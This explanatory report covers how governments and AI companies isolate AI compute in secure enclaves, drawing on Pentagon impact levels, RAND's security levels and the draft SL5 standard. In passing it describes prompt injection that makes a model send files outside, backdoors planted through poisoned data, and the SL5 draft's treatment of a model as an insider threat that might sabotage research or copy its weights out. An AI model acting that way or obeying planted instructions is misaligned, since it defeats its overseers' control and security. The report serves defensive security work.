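# Siloing AI compute: secure enclaves and the benefits of commercial innovation

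## What does it mean to silo AI compute?

Siloing AI compute means keeping sensitive AI work on separate computers, often with separate staff, software or data, so that little passes in or out. Governments do this to protect state secrets. Some AI companies are preparing to do it to protect their most capable models. Armies and intelligence agencies have run closed computer networks for decades. AI makes this more awkward because commercial companies now build most of the technology that goes inside.

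### Compute, training and weights

"Compute" is short for computing power. In AI, it covers specialized chips, the data centers that house them and the networks that connect them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) counts compute as one of three technical inputs to AI, along with data and algorithms (the procedures that turn data into a working model).

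A model needs compute at two stages, training and inference. In training, a program runs huge amounts of text, images or other data through the model and adjusts the numbers inside it until it performs well. For a large model, this takes weeks to months on tens of thousands of high-end chips, according to *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026). The result is a fixed file. Inference is the everyday use of that file, such as when someone types a question and the model computes an answer. A single answer takes very little compute compared with a training run, but people request so many that inference already used most of the world's AI compute by 2024, according to Sastry and colleagues.

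Training a model produces numbers called weights. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up about 140 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Frontier models, the most capable at a given time, can be much larger, but they are still files, and anyone with access to a file can copy it and leave the original in place. A chip, by contrast, is a physical object that its owner can lock in a room.

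The developer of an open model publishes the weights for others to download, while customers of a closed model send their questions to the developer's own service and never get the weights. These are the standard terms, as given in USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a guide from a US congressional commission on China. Closed weights are valuable, and *CloakLM* (2026) describes them as months of engineering and millions of dollars of computing in compact form. A competitor with a copy could run or adapt the model at negligible cost, according to the paper. The competitor would still need chips, but far fewer than the training run took.

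Weights are worth guarding because a thief can carry a model out of a building. The same portability makes a useful enclave possible, since an agency can bring a model into the enclave with the developer's permission and use it there without having to train its own.

### Enclaves and degrees of separation

In this report, an enclave is a set of computers with restricted access, separated from other networks to protect what runs on it. Chip designers also use "secure enclave" for a protected area inside a processor. ExpressVPN's *Secure enclave* describes this area as a hardware-isolated space that protects its data even if the machine's operating system is compromised. NIST's *Confidential Computing*, the US standards agency's entry on the wider technique, is about isolating encrypted data in memory while a processor works on it. An enclave of computers may well contain chips with this feature,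 but "enclave" on its own will mean the computers, the network and often the building around them.

AI compute can be siloed to different degrees. The most detailed public scale is the Pentagon's Impact Levels (2, 4, 5 and 6), which grade cloud systems (computers that a provider runs and customers rent over a network) by how sensitive the data is and how much harm its loss would do. The *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025), from the Pentagon's information technology agency, DISA, sets out the rules.

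The loosest form of siloing is a restricted account in a shared cloud. Impact Level 2 is for public and other low-risk data. Military users reach it over the internet and share hardware with the provider's other customers. Level 4 is for unclassified information that agencies have a duty to safeguard. Other customers may still use the same machines, but the provider must show strong virtual separation, such as encryption and access rules that keep customers out of each other's data.

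A dedicated government region, a part of a provider's cloud that serves only government customers, is stricter. This is how people usually picture Impact Level 5 (IL5), the grade for the more sensitive unclassified data. DISA allows federal agencies to share IL5 machines with one another but requires physical separation from everyone else. The guide is not entirely consistent on this point. Another passage allows logical separation (by software rather than separate hardware) at the same level, and a note marks the IL5 rules as under review. Providers also add their own conditions. Google Cloud's *U.S. Department of Defense (DoD) Provisional Authorization*, for instance, requires IL5 customers to use a package of controls named Assured Workloads.

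The best-known AI system at this level is GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for commercial chatbots. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and ChatGPT and Grok joined on August 31, 2026 (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). A typical IL5 job would be drafting a shipping plan for a supply officer. *US Department Of War Deploys ChatGPT Mil, Grok For Government On GenAI.mil* (Free Press Journal, 2026) lists planning, logistics and administration among the portal's uses. By September, the portal had about half a million "power users" (Harper, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, 2026).

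Impact Level 6 (IL6) covers information classified up to secret and requires much stricter separation than the levels below it. DISA calls an IL6 system "a SECRET enclave" and requires it to be closed and self-contained. The hardware must be dedicated to federal customers and sit in a facility approved for classified work. Users connect through SIPRNet, the Pentagon's secret network, or through other approved circuits. A provider needs a contract with a federal department to offer IL6 service. DISA still expects the isolated system to be "an exact or close copy" of what the provider sells commercially.

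Work at this level could include combining secret reports from many units into one picture for a commander. Palantir, a data-analysis company, sells the military a toolkit named Maven for this kind of job, and Anthropic's model Claude was used inside Maven on classified networks, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026).

DISA's guide has no Impact Level 7 (IL7), because it covers information only up to secret and leaves anything higher to other policies. Officials use the label anyway, and Breaking Defense describes it as "a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems". Little is public about the work done at this level, but a plausible example is an intelligence analyst asking a model to search intercepted phone calls. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced that eight companies would provide AI for both IL6 and IL7. Federal News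 Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) quotes an official who wants to extend GenAI.mil to both levels.

The most isolated option is the air gap, in which a protected system has no network connection to the outside. Josefowitz (2022), in *Definition of "Air Gapped"*, discusses a common technical definition under which the systems have no physical connection and data moves between them only by hand. One proposal in that discussion was to rule out wireless connections too. To add a new model to an air-gapped system, someone has to carry it in on a drive. Viggh and Tsagaratos (2026), in *Securing Intelligence*, a report from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, recommend air-gapped AI for national defense, research laboratories and critical infrastructure, arguing that a cloud provider can otherwise see everything its customers ask.

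Vendors use "air gap" more loosely. TechTarget's *air gapping* includes "logical air gaps", where two systems share a network and only encryption or access rules separate them. The strict definition excludes these. An IL6 cloud is a borderline case. It has many network connections, but they lead to SIPRNet rather than the open internet, so whether it is air-gapped depends on where one draws the boundary. An air-gapped system can also span several sites if they share a private network that has no link to anything else.

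### Government secrets and company models

People who argue about siloing sometimes mean different things by it, because a government's secret workloads and a company's best models need different kinds of protection.

In the government case, both the data and the questions are secret. A prompt about a particular missile site reveals the agency's interest in it, even if the answer is useless. The model itself may be a product that any business can buy. Its developer trains it outside the enclave, and the agency brings in a copy. The enclave then mostly runs inference, perhaps with some further training on secret files.

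In the company case, the secrets are the model and the research that produced it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out draft requirements for Security Level 5, the highest of five levels that the research organization RAND proposed for protecting AI models. Its design puts the weights in smaller enclaves inside an air-gapped network. Its main intended user is a company close to automating its own AI research. Such a company would have to train models and run experiments behind the barrier, a far bigger undertaking than answering questions there.

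The two cases can overlap. Breaking Defense noted reports in May 2026 that the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles US signals intelligence, was using Anthropic's Mythos model before its public release. In a case like that, the agency would prefer to keep its questions private from the company, which would prefer that the agency not copy the model's weights.

### Why the question arises now

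During the Cold War, governments paid for many of the most advanced computers, especially for codebreaking and nuclear weapons design. The computers an agency sealed off were often the best available. The agency gave up some contact with outside researchers but did not obviously fall behind them.

That has changed in AI. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) compared the leading systems of companies with those of governments and universities between 2019 and March 2025. The performance of the companies' systems grew by a factor of 2.7 a year, and that of the public systems by a factor of 1.9. At those rates the ratio between them doubles about every two years. By the end of the period the largest known public system, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had 22% of the performance of xAI's Colossus. The comparison covers only known systems, and an intelligence agency could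 own machines that no outsider has counted. But closing the gap would take a very large secret data center, which would be hard to hide because it would use so much electricity.

The dependence extends beyond chips to cloud computing. Sastry and colleagues note that Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the cloud market outside China, and that most major developers of large models belong to one of these companies or have a computing partnership with one. Governments are customers in this market. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, discuss NSPM-11, a June 2026 presidential directive on AI in national security. Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, writes that "the national security enterprise runs on AI infrastructure it does not own." He thinks the government could not replicate the technology or easily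 stop using it.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic illustrates what this means in practice. Anthropic was the first AI company to put its models on the Pentagon's classified systems, but it then refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of its model in lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, a status usually reserved for foreign firms, and President Trump set a six-month deadline for phasing out its products. Military users were slow to comply, Federal News Network reported, and many people across the government thought Anthropic's tools were better than the alternatives. As of September, officials expected to have all classified AI work on other commercial suppliers' models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). *Classified Networks AI Agreements*,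 the War Department's announcement of the eight company deals, lists the use of several vendors as the protection against dependence and includes no plan for the Pentagon to have its own model.

### Inward and outward flow

The barrier around an enclave is there to stop secrets from leaving. If the enclave gets its contents from outside rather than being self-sufficient, the barrier must also let other things through in both directions.

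Inward flow is the movement of commercial advances into the enclave: new weights, software updates, better chips, published methods and people who know how to use them. When a developer releases an improved model, an ordinary business can use it the same day. An air-gapped agency must first obtain the weights, check them for tampering, carry them across the air gap, get them to run on the chips inside and win approval to use them. The lag is the time between a model's commercial release and its availability in the enclave.

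Outward flow is the movement of an enclave's results into the wider economy. Suppose engineers on a classified project find a way to run the same model on half as many chips. In a commercial laboratory, they might publish the method or build it into a product, and competitors would be using something similar within months. Economists call this a spillover, a benefit of one group's research to others who did not pay for it. If the method stays classified, nobody outside the enclave benefits from it or contributes improvements.

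Which of these flows matters more depends on who is behind the barrier. An agency that mostly runs other people's models has reason to worry about what comes in. A company that walls off its best model also has to consider what no longer goes out, because customers cannot use the model and outside researchers cannot test it. The kind of work also matters. An office that only needs a finished model can manage with a delivery every few months, but a team doing AI research inside would lack the papers, code and conversations that commercial researchers get every day.

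## Why put AI compute in a secure enclave?

People who favor enclaves accept less exchange with commercial researchers because they think leaving the work exposed could do more harm. They worry that thieves could copy a model or the methods behind it, saboteurs could tamper with it, secret data could leak through it, and suppliers could switch it off.

### Theft of weights

The case for secure enclaves usually starts with *Securing AI Model Weights*, the study in which RAND (2024) proposed its five security levels. The study focuses on weights partly because training a model costs so much more than using it. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a stolen copy would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The thief could also use the model without restrictions.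 A developer can block a customer who asks for help with a cyberattack, but it cannot control how a thief uses a private copy or take the copy back.

RAND's team drew on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies to list 38 ways to steal weights, or "attack vectors", in nine categories. Many are ordinary, such as guessing a password or exploiting software that nobody has updated. Others require spies, who might bribe an employee or get a recruit hired. Some are physical, up to an armed break-in, and a few apply only to AI, such as training an imitation on the model's answers. Attackers have already used the vast majority of the 38 somewhere. Some are cheap. For example, a $180 USB cable can give an outsider full remote control of a computer.

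Strength in one category does not make up for weakness in another. A company can guard its main servers perfectly and still have the weights stolen from a forgotten second copy. An air gap is not enough either, because the list includes ways to break into air-gapped networks, as well as "side-channel" attacks, which extract secrets from signals a machine gives off as it runs.

RAND defined each security level by the attacker it should stop. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a follow-up RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), reprints the size of the attacker's operation for each level.

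| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Rough size of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers after easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million, or one insider with access |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies on standard operations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
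| SL5 | The most capable states on top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

SL5 is meant to stop attackers with a hundred times the budget of those at SL4. RAND's benchmark for SL5 also introduces full isolation, keeping weights on a completely separate network except when they are in production use. In 2024 the researchers wrote that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible". Their experts largely agreed about the lower levels but disagreed about the higher ones. Some thought SL3 measures would hold off anyone. Others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. If they are right, even a very good enclave would only make theft slower and more expensive.

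The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group that includes security engineers from leading AI companies, took the last row of the table as its threat model and assumed attackers have expertise years ahead of public knowledge. In the group's draft standard, Thiergart and colleagues extend protection beyond the weights to research and software that would help a rival build a similar model, and to the model's inputs and outputs.

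The Security Level 5 (SL5) Taskforce wants AI companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. Companies can delay that decision, but secure buildings and specialized chips take years to plan. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's project page, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, companies on their present path will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5.

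### Theft of research methods

A stolen model becomes outdated, but a stolen method can improve every model the thief builds afterward. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. A rival that obtained this technique before it was published would not have gained a finished model, but could have made each of its later models much more useful.

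Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models about every eight months, which is close to a threefold improvement each year. Developers also used about five times as much compute each year to train their leading models, so the combined gain was roughly fifteenfold a year. A country that cannot buy enough chips has trouble matching the growth in compute, but it could steal some of the better methods.

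Methods are also harder to secure than weights, which sit on servers. A method may be in code, meeting notes, chat messages and the memories of several dozen people. The RAND team counted 44 attack vectors for methods, six of them new, including former employees and someone reading a screen over a researcher's shoulder. The experts they consulted thought even amateurs could carry out several of the 44, mainly because these depend more on staff carelessness than on the attacker's skill. An enclave that protects methods therefore has to cover the researchers and their conversations as well as the machines.

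### Sabotage

Some attackers would rather damage a model than copy it, for example by planting a backdoor, a hidden behavior that stays dormant until a particular signal triggers it. Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, points out in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that a foreign power could plant backdoors for use in a war without hurting the developer's profits in peacetime. The developer has little financial reason to prevent harm that falls on everyone else, and it risks falling behind if it spends heavily on security and its competitors do not. Nevo concludes that the market will not produce enough security without government help.

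An enclave makes it much harder to reach a training run from outside, but it offers less protection against data that was poisoned before it was brought in. Thiergart and colleagues require screening of all outside data, though they concede that reliably detecting poisoned data is still an open research problem.

### Gaps in data center standards

*Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a review by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, concludes that the standards behind companies' security audits were not written with AI training in mind. These standards include NIST's main catalog of security controls and the international standard ISO 27001. Passing such an audit therefore may not show that a company's AI training is secure.

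The standards do not define weights as critical data. They also give too little guidance on checkpoints, the copies of a model that a developer saves during training so that a failure does not waste weeks of work. Checkpoints are portable, so a thief does not have to wait for the final version.

Conventional defenses monitor the traffic that enters and leaves a building, but most traffic in a training cluster runs between chips inside it. The volume is too large for the usual monitoring tools, and the networks that link the chips have no built-in points for inspection. The systems that start, update and manage the machines are also vulnerable, because an intruder who takes over one of them can spread across the cluster. Operators who notice an intruder must weigh the threat against the compute wasted by every hour of shutdown. Few standards outside classified work require enough protection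 against interception of the signals that equipment gives off.

The Foundation for American Innovation recommends keeping the standards and adding AI requirements to NIST's catalog, which is also how the SL5 draft works. Its review covers only data centers where a single owner trains frontier models, and is based on rules rather than break-ins. The review gives good reason to distrust an ordinary certificate, but it does not settle whether the remedy has to be an air gap.

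### Secret data and dependence on suppliers

Government rules already require closed systems for classified data, but companies have secrets too. Viggh and Tsagaratos cite Samsung, whose proprietary source code leaked through ChatGPT after employees typed it into the chatbot. Viggh and Tsagaratos also warn of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. For example, instructions hidden in a document might make the model send other files to an outside address. A model inside an air-gapped enclave could still try to follow the instructions, but it would have no connection over which to send the files.

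They also count "operational independence" among the benefits of air-gapped AI. A customer who uses a model through a developer's service needs the developer's continued cooperation, and the developer could suspend the account, retire the model or change its terms, possibly in the middle of a military operation. An agency with a copy of the weights on its own machines can keep using the model if any of this happens.

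A local copy of a model protects an agency from a sudden cutoff, but this protection has limits. If the enclave is a commercial cloud region, the supplier still operates the hardware. A model that no longer gets updates also falls behind newer ones, so the agency still needs somebody to build the next model. A local copy also does not help when the government itself orders a phase-out, as it did with Anthropic's products.

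### Models that do research or break codes

Two recent developments have strengthened the case for enclaves. One is AI that automates AI research. A thief who steals an automated researcher gets more than the product an ordinary model would provide, because it can invent new methods and build better models. The harm therefore grows with time, and a lead of several months may be worth far more than it used to be.

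Automation also weakens a commercial argument against isolation. In 2024 RAND assumed that most uses of a frontier model required it to be available online, which made it hard to cut off. Thiergart and colleagues expect that to change as developers get more of a model's value from internal research and less from serving customers, because a company loses less by isolating a model that it mainly uses itself. The draft also treats the model as a possible insider threat. A model with the wrong goals might sabotage research or try to copy itself out of the building, and many of the barriers that stop spies would also stop this.

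The other development is AI that finds weaknesses in widely used cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement on December 5 that their researchers had separately found such weaknesses while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They are not publishing their methods. The weaknesses do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that US security agencies had made a similar assessment three days earlier.

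In July, Anthropic had published two attacks that its Claude Mythos Preview model helped find. One was on HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme, and the other was on a simplified version of the common cipher AES. Neither affected any system in use, so publishing them put nobody's data at risk, whereas the December findings concern cryptography that protects the internet today.

The method is an especially strong candidate for an enclave. It may be short enough to leak in an email, and a copy of the model might be able to find it again. Changing the encryption later would not protect messages already intercepted and stored. Sabin (2026), in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*, reported the NSA's warning that adversaries are already collecting data to unlock once AI breakthroughs mature. The companies have not disclosed whether they keep the findings in an enclave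 or only limit who can see them.

### Should one secure project do the work?

Some people go further and want a national project. Harris and Harris (2025) spent a year examining how the United States could run one to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at every task. For their report, *America's Superintelligence Project*, they interviewed more than 100 people, including intelligence officers, special forces operators and AI researchers. They conclude that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI lab.

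Harris and Harris fear that when an American lab gets close to superintelligence, Chinese spies will copy what they need, sabotage the lab's remaining work and pass the material to Chinese companies, which will finish first. If that is right, moving faster does not help a lab that cannot keep its secrets. Harris and Harris want a new data center with security built in from the start, tied to intelligence operations that disrupt rival projects. They also want a chain of command like the one for nuclear weapons, and eventually a way to bring the benefits to the public.

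Much of their evidence comes from anonymous insiders, and they have blacked out parts of the text, so readers can't check the claim that spies have penetrated every lab. They also cite public cases, such as a former Google engineer who stole AI trade secrets for Chinese firms, but these show only that spies are trying and sometimes succeed. The two leave open whether the US government should take over the labs or hire them, and they think many of their security measures are worth having without a national project.

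Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, share the worry about theft but see a race for dominance as dangerous in itself. They argue that if one state seems about to gain decisive power through AI, its rivals will sabotage the attempt, by cyberattack or even by bombing data centers. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. To keep this deterrence stable, they recommend making data centers more transparent to other states and building them far from cities.

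A sealed national project fits badly with that advice. It would concentrate the most important work in one place, making it a good target, and hide it from the rivals who most need reassurance. Hendrycks and colleagues want strong protection for model weights, mainly to keep them from terrorists and other rogue actors. On RAND's scale, stopping well-resourced terrorist groups requires SL3, although a hostile small state might require SL4. The argument from Hendrycks and colleagues therefore supports good security, but it doesn't clearly support the strictest level.

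Much of the disagreement is about how easy sabotage is. Hendrycks and colleagues think it is relatively easy, so a heavily fortified site would provoke an attack it could not survive. Harris and Harris think a purpose-built site could withstand one. Nevo proposes something between a national project and leaving security to the companies. The government would first pay for security tools and small pilot sites, then spend tens of billions of dollars building secure data centers. It would own the buildings and run them with private partners, as the Energy Department does with its national laboratories. Companies could continue to develop models separately and would have a secure place to put the most dangerous ones.

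### Would the secrets stay secret anyway?

Rivals may find the same methods on their own, and an enclave cannot prevent that. The cryptography findings weaken the case for secrecy, because two companies made such discoveries separately and anyone can find a weakness in mathematics. The companies acknowledge in their statement that "American labs are not the only research labs".

Technical leads can also be short. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in 13 months. He uses the figure to argue against scrapping safety rules for speed, but it also counts against expensive secrecy. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because Chinese researchers could have closed the gap through their own discoveries, published papers or stolen work, and an enclave would be valuable only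 against theft.

The best reply is that even a short delay can be worth having. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define a method's "shelf life" as the time before it becomes outdated or someone else discovers it, which they think ranges from weeks to years. For the cryptography findings, a delay gives time to move to safer encryption, which Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to do for their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned. For an ordinary improvement in training, a few weeks' lead may not justify the research time lost by using an enclave.

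Weights, unlike methods, can't be rediscovered by having a good idea. A rival that wants an equivalent model has to pay for the chips, data and engineers to train one. Using stolen methods also requires those resources, which limits what a small group could do with them. A major state is less constrained, since it probably has plenty of all three.

The other objection is that knowledge travels with people. Participants in RAND's workshop pointed out that some of the most important ideas in AI are compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. One example they gave was the attention mechanism, a technique central to modern language models. An air gap also doesn't stop staff from changing jobs or speaking at conferences, or researchers from learning from published papers.

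RAND proposes compartmentalization, dividing the work so that few people know all of it. This helps most with large, complicated methods. An engineer might remember the idea behind a training system but not its tens of thousands of lines of code, let alone terabytes of weights. Compartmentalization does little to protect an idea that takes two sentences to explain, unless the organization also restricts whom its researchers meet and where they travel. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect such restrictions to disrupt daily work more than protecting weights does. They accept that a company might reasonably choose different security levels for its weights and its methods, such as level 4 for weights and only level 2 for methods.

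## How does a strict enclave work, and what does each barrier cost?

The most detailed public design for a strict enclave is the draft SL5 standard, which Thiergart and colleagues published in March 2026 as version 0.1. So far it covers only measures that need years of preparation. It gives no figures for delays or prices, so any estimate of either has to start from the rules and how they would affect ordinary work.

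Suppose a researcher at an AI company works inside such an enclave. A university group has just published a training method that it says achieves the same performance with less compute, and has put the code and a small dataset online. In an ordinary lab, the researcher could download both and start an experiment the same day.

### The air gap

The outer layer of the enclave, the "SL5 Network", has no connection to any outside network. The company develops, trains and internally uses its models there. The network can include several buildings, even a city office far from the data center, as long as encrypted links join them. Each link needs at least two encryption devices in a row, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic.

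An attacker on the internet then has no direct route to the machines, and a stolen password is of little use to someone who can't get into the building. Allowing a city office also avoids a staffing problem. In *Security*, a talk given ten months before the draft, Thiergart (2025) doubted that companies could get their best engineers to move to the desert and work beside a data center.

The air gap cuts off everything that normally arrives over the internet. The researcher can read about the new method on a computer in a "Black Zone", an area with no network path to protected material, but she can't send the code from there to her workstation. Her software can't fetch a missing package, and an AI assistant inside the enclave can't search the web.

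Most AI data centers rely heavily on such connections. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft NIST publication numbered SP 800-239, describes centers that take in live data for training and let models look up outside documents before answering. For some high-security centers, it suggests gateways that limit how fast data can enter and leave. Such gateways disrupt work much less than an air gap, but they leave attackers a path. The draft is an early analysis, open for comment until September. It leaves buildings and staff to a separate project, and it found no established standards specifically for AI data centers.

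### Screening what comes in

To get the method into the enclave, someone has to download it to a staging area, which the SL5 draft requires to be physically separate from the internal systems. Software there checks everything a model might later read, including datasets, code, configuration files and images, and quarantines anything suspicious or ambiguous. Human reviewers then examine the quarantined material, or a sample of it if there is too much.

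The staging area will probably screen the researcher's download closely, because the draft suggests stricter checks for training data and for code that runs the infrastructure. The download may also be larger than she expects, since modern AI code depends on many other packages and any that the enclave doesn't already have must be screened too. That includes the latest version of a common framework, if the method needs it.

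Attackers have used this route before. Guo and Tomlinson recount that in December 2022, attackers got a malicious package named torchtriton into the supply chain of PyTorch, one of the most widely used AI frameworks. In 2024, a criminal group named NullBulge poisoned code on GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where AI developers share their work. A researcher in a hurry could have installed either without noticing anything wrong.

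Screening should catch known malware and clumsy tampering. It is much less reliable against a skilled attacker, who might spread a backdoor across thousands of harmless-looking training examples, or write code meant to fool the AI system reviewing it. Thiergart and colleagues say the best available defenses are "insufficient against sophisticated adversaries", the attackers that SL5 is supposed to stop. They require companies to invest in better detection but do not know whether it will become available. In the meantime, companies would record which version of the detector checked each item, so that they can rescan old data when the detector improves.

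Screening delays legitimate material and may still miss some of the most dangerous material. A company can make the detector more sensitive, but that usually creates more false alarms for the reviewers to check. If the university group fixes a bug the following week, the new version has to go through screening too.

### From a small experiment to the real model

Once the code is inside, the researcher can try the method on a small model straight away. The draft allows code to run on the broader SL5 Network without full human review, as long as it stays in confined environments with few privileges. This is mainly for AI models that write and run their own research experiments, but it helps human researchers too.

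Her difficulties start when she wants to use it on the company's best model. That model's weights are in a "Weight Enclave", a smaller air-gapped network inside the larger one. Any training, fine-tuning or inference that uses the protected weights happens there, as does interpretability research on them, which examines the numbers inside a model to find out how it works.

A Weight Enclave runs only approved software. Each program must pass testing and then receive a digital signature, a mathematical stamp that no longer matches if anyone changes the program. This would make it very hard for an intruder who got in, or an AI model trying to copy itself out, to run a program that copies the weights.

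The draft also bans interactive coding inside a Weight Enclave, which may be the most frustrating rule for researchers. Training methods that work on small models often run into problems on large ones. A researcher would normally pause the run, look at a few values, change a line and try again. Inside the enclave, every changed line has to go back through testing and signing. If that takes one working day, ten small corrections that might otherwise take an afternoon would take two weeks.

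Some operations also need approval from two people. Companies choose which ones, though anything done to the weights themselves requires at least one specially vetted custodian. Requiring a second approval makes it harder for a bribed employee to cause harm, but it can delay a job when an approver is unavailable.

The checks extend to the AI chips, or accelerators. In most data centers, an ordinary computer, the host, controls several accelerators and can read much of their memory. SL5 accelerators would block that access. They would receive encrypted data, decrypt it internally, and encrypt the results before the host could read them. They would also run only signed code, even if an attacker had complete control of the host.

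Even with signatures, an attacker might combine approved operations into a sequence that leaks data. To prevent this, the draft suggests that the accelerator could check that operations run in an approved order, or the company could allow only "fused kernels", larger blocks of code that it has verified as a whole.

The rule's effect on the new method depends on how deep into the software the method goes. If it only changes the order in which the model sees its training data, it can probably reuse approved operations. If it needs a new way of multiplying numbers on the chip, somebody has to write that operation, show that it can't leak data alone or combined with other operations, and get it signed. Many efficiency gains in AI come from this kind of low-level work, so the rule could put the greatest burden on some of the most valuable improvements.

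Current accelerators do not meet all the requirements. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a protected area of the host's processor for some of their isolation, and that commercial designs are not built to withstand physical attacks. A company that wants better chips has to persuade the manufacturer before the design is final. It may have little influence, because the small number of AI hardware vendors weakens buyers' bargaining power, according to the Foundation for American Innovation.

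### A cap on outgoing data

All of these defenses could fail, so the draft adds a physical limit on how fast data can leave a Weight Enclave. Hardware at the boundary would hold outgoing traffic below a fixed rate, even if an intruder had taken over every computer inside. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* makes the same point about network cables, whose capacity stays limited even after someone has broken the security rules.

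The protection comes from the model's size. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 8 trillion bits. Sending it out would take about 93 days at 1 megabit (one million bits) per second, but only 80 seconds at 100 gigabits per second, a speed that data center links commonly reach.

Thiergart and colleagues do not set a cap and list the right threshold as an open question, so the rates in the table are illustrative. The last column assumes that the thief first compresses the model to 4 bits per parameter, which usually reduces quality somewhat but leaves the model usable.

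| Outgoing rate (illustrative) | Time to copy at 8 bits per parameter | Time to copy at 4 bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 46 days |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 11 hours |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 100 gigabits per second | 80 seconds | 40 seconds |

A thief who needs 80 seconds probably won't get caught, but one who needs weeks may well be, especially since the theft would use up the whole connection and stall legitimate traffic. Even the slowest rate in the table, 1 megabit per second, doesn't protect a compact research method, because a thousand characters of code would take less than a hundredth of a second to send.

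The cap also does little to stop someone from collecting the model's answers to train an imitation, because a 1-megabit-per-second connection can carry about 11 gigabytes of text a day. The cap therefore has to be combined with monitoring. It also depends on the model being much larger than any data that legitimately needs to leave the enclave, and the draft requires other controls when the model is not.

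A cap as low as 1 megabit per second would hardly limit someone reading plain text, since it allows roughly 20,000 English words every second. The researcher can easily get her test scores and error graphs out, but exporting the model's internal values would be much slower. If the model has 100 layers and each layer produces 10,000 two-byte numbers per token, the values for a single token would take 16 seconds to transfer, and those for a short paragraph about half an hour. This is why the draft keeps interpretability work inside the Weight Enclave, where the cap does not apply but the ban on unsigned code does.

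A company could also have thousands of AI agents working at once, and their combined output could fill the connection. The draft suggests removing the models' written reasoning before answers leave the enclave, or sending out only summaries. The most capable model might write a short plan for an experiment, and a weaker model outside would carry it out. Each of these saves bandwidth by discarding something. Written reasoning, for instance, helps people work out why an experiment failed or whether a model is behaving badly, so they would have to do that work inside.

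### Training across several sites

The cap causes a much bigger problem for companies that train one model at several sites. They do this because a single site may not have enough electricity or cooling. Microsoft, for example, links distant data centers with dedicated fiber-optic cables so they can train a model together, according to Guo and Tomlinson.

In the usual form of such training, each site works on different data and calculates a small adjustment for every parameter in the model. The sites combine their adjustments, update the model and begin the next step. A full set of adjustments is therefore about as large as the model. With the trillion-parameter model and the 1-megabit cap, a single exchange would take about three months, and a training run needs many thousands of exchanges. The hardware can't let adjustments through while blocking stolen weights, because both are just very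 large amounts of data.

Under the draft, each Weight Enclave must fit in one facility and can't have a direct network connection to another. Anything too big for the cap must travel on encrypted drives. Delivering the trillion-parameter model by drive once a day moves data at an average of 93 megabits per second, far faster than the capped line, but limits sites to one exchange a day. Thiergart and colleagues suggest, as a speculative example, that daily deliveries might be enough for some reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores. Sites could perhaps spend the day on separate attempts and share what they learned in the evening. The usual method of training a large model from scratch would not work with daily deliveries.

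The authors would like to avoid the drives, but they leave open whether any long-distance connection can be safe from the most capable states, even with several encryption devices in a row. If none can, a company inside an enclave would have to find enough power for a whole training run in one place or invent new ways to train, while competitors outside could keep adding sites. The researcher also couldn't use her new method as published if it saves compute by spreading work across data centers.

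### Buildings and staff

To keep eavesdroppers from picking up the signals that computers give off, the draft borrows from the rules for rooms where US intelligence agencies handle their most sensitive material. Protected equipment must be in a "Red Zone", a sealed space with radio shielding, soundproof walls and separate treatment of the power supply. It can have windows only if safety codes require them.

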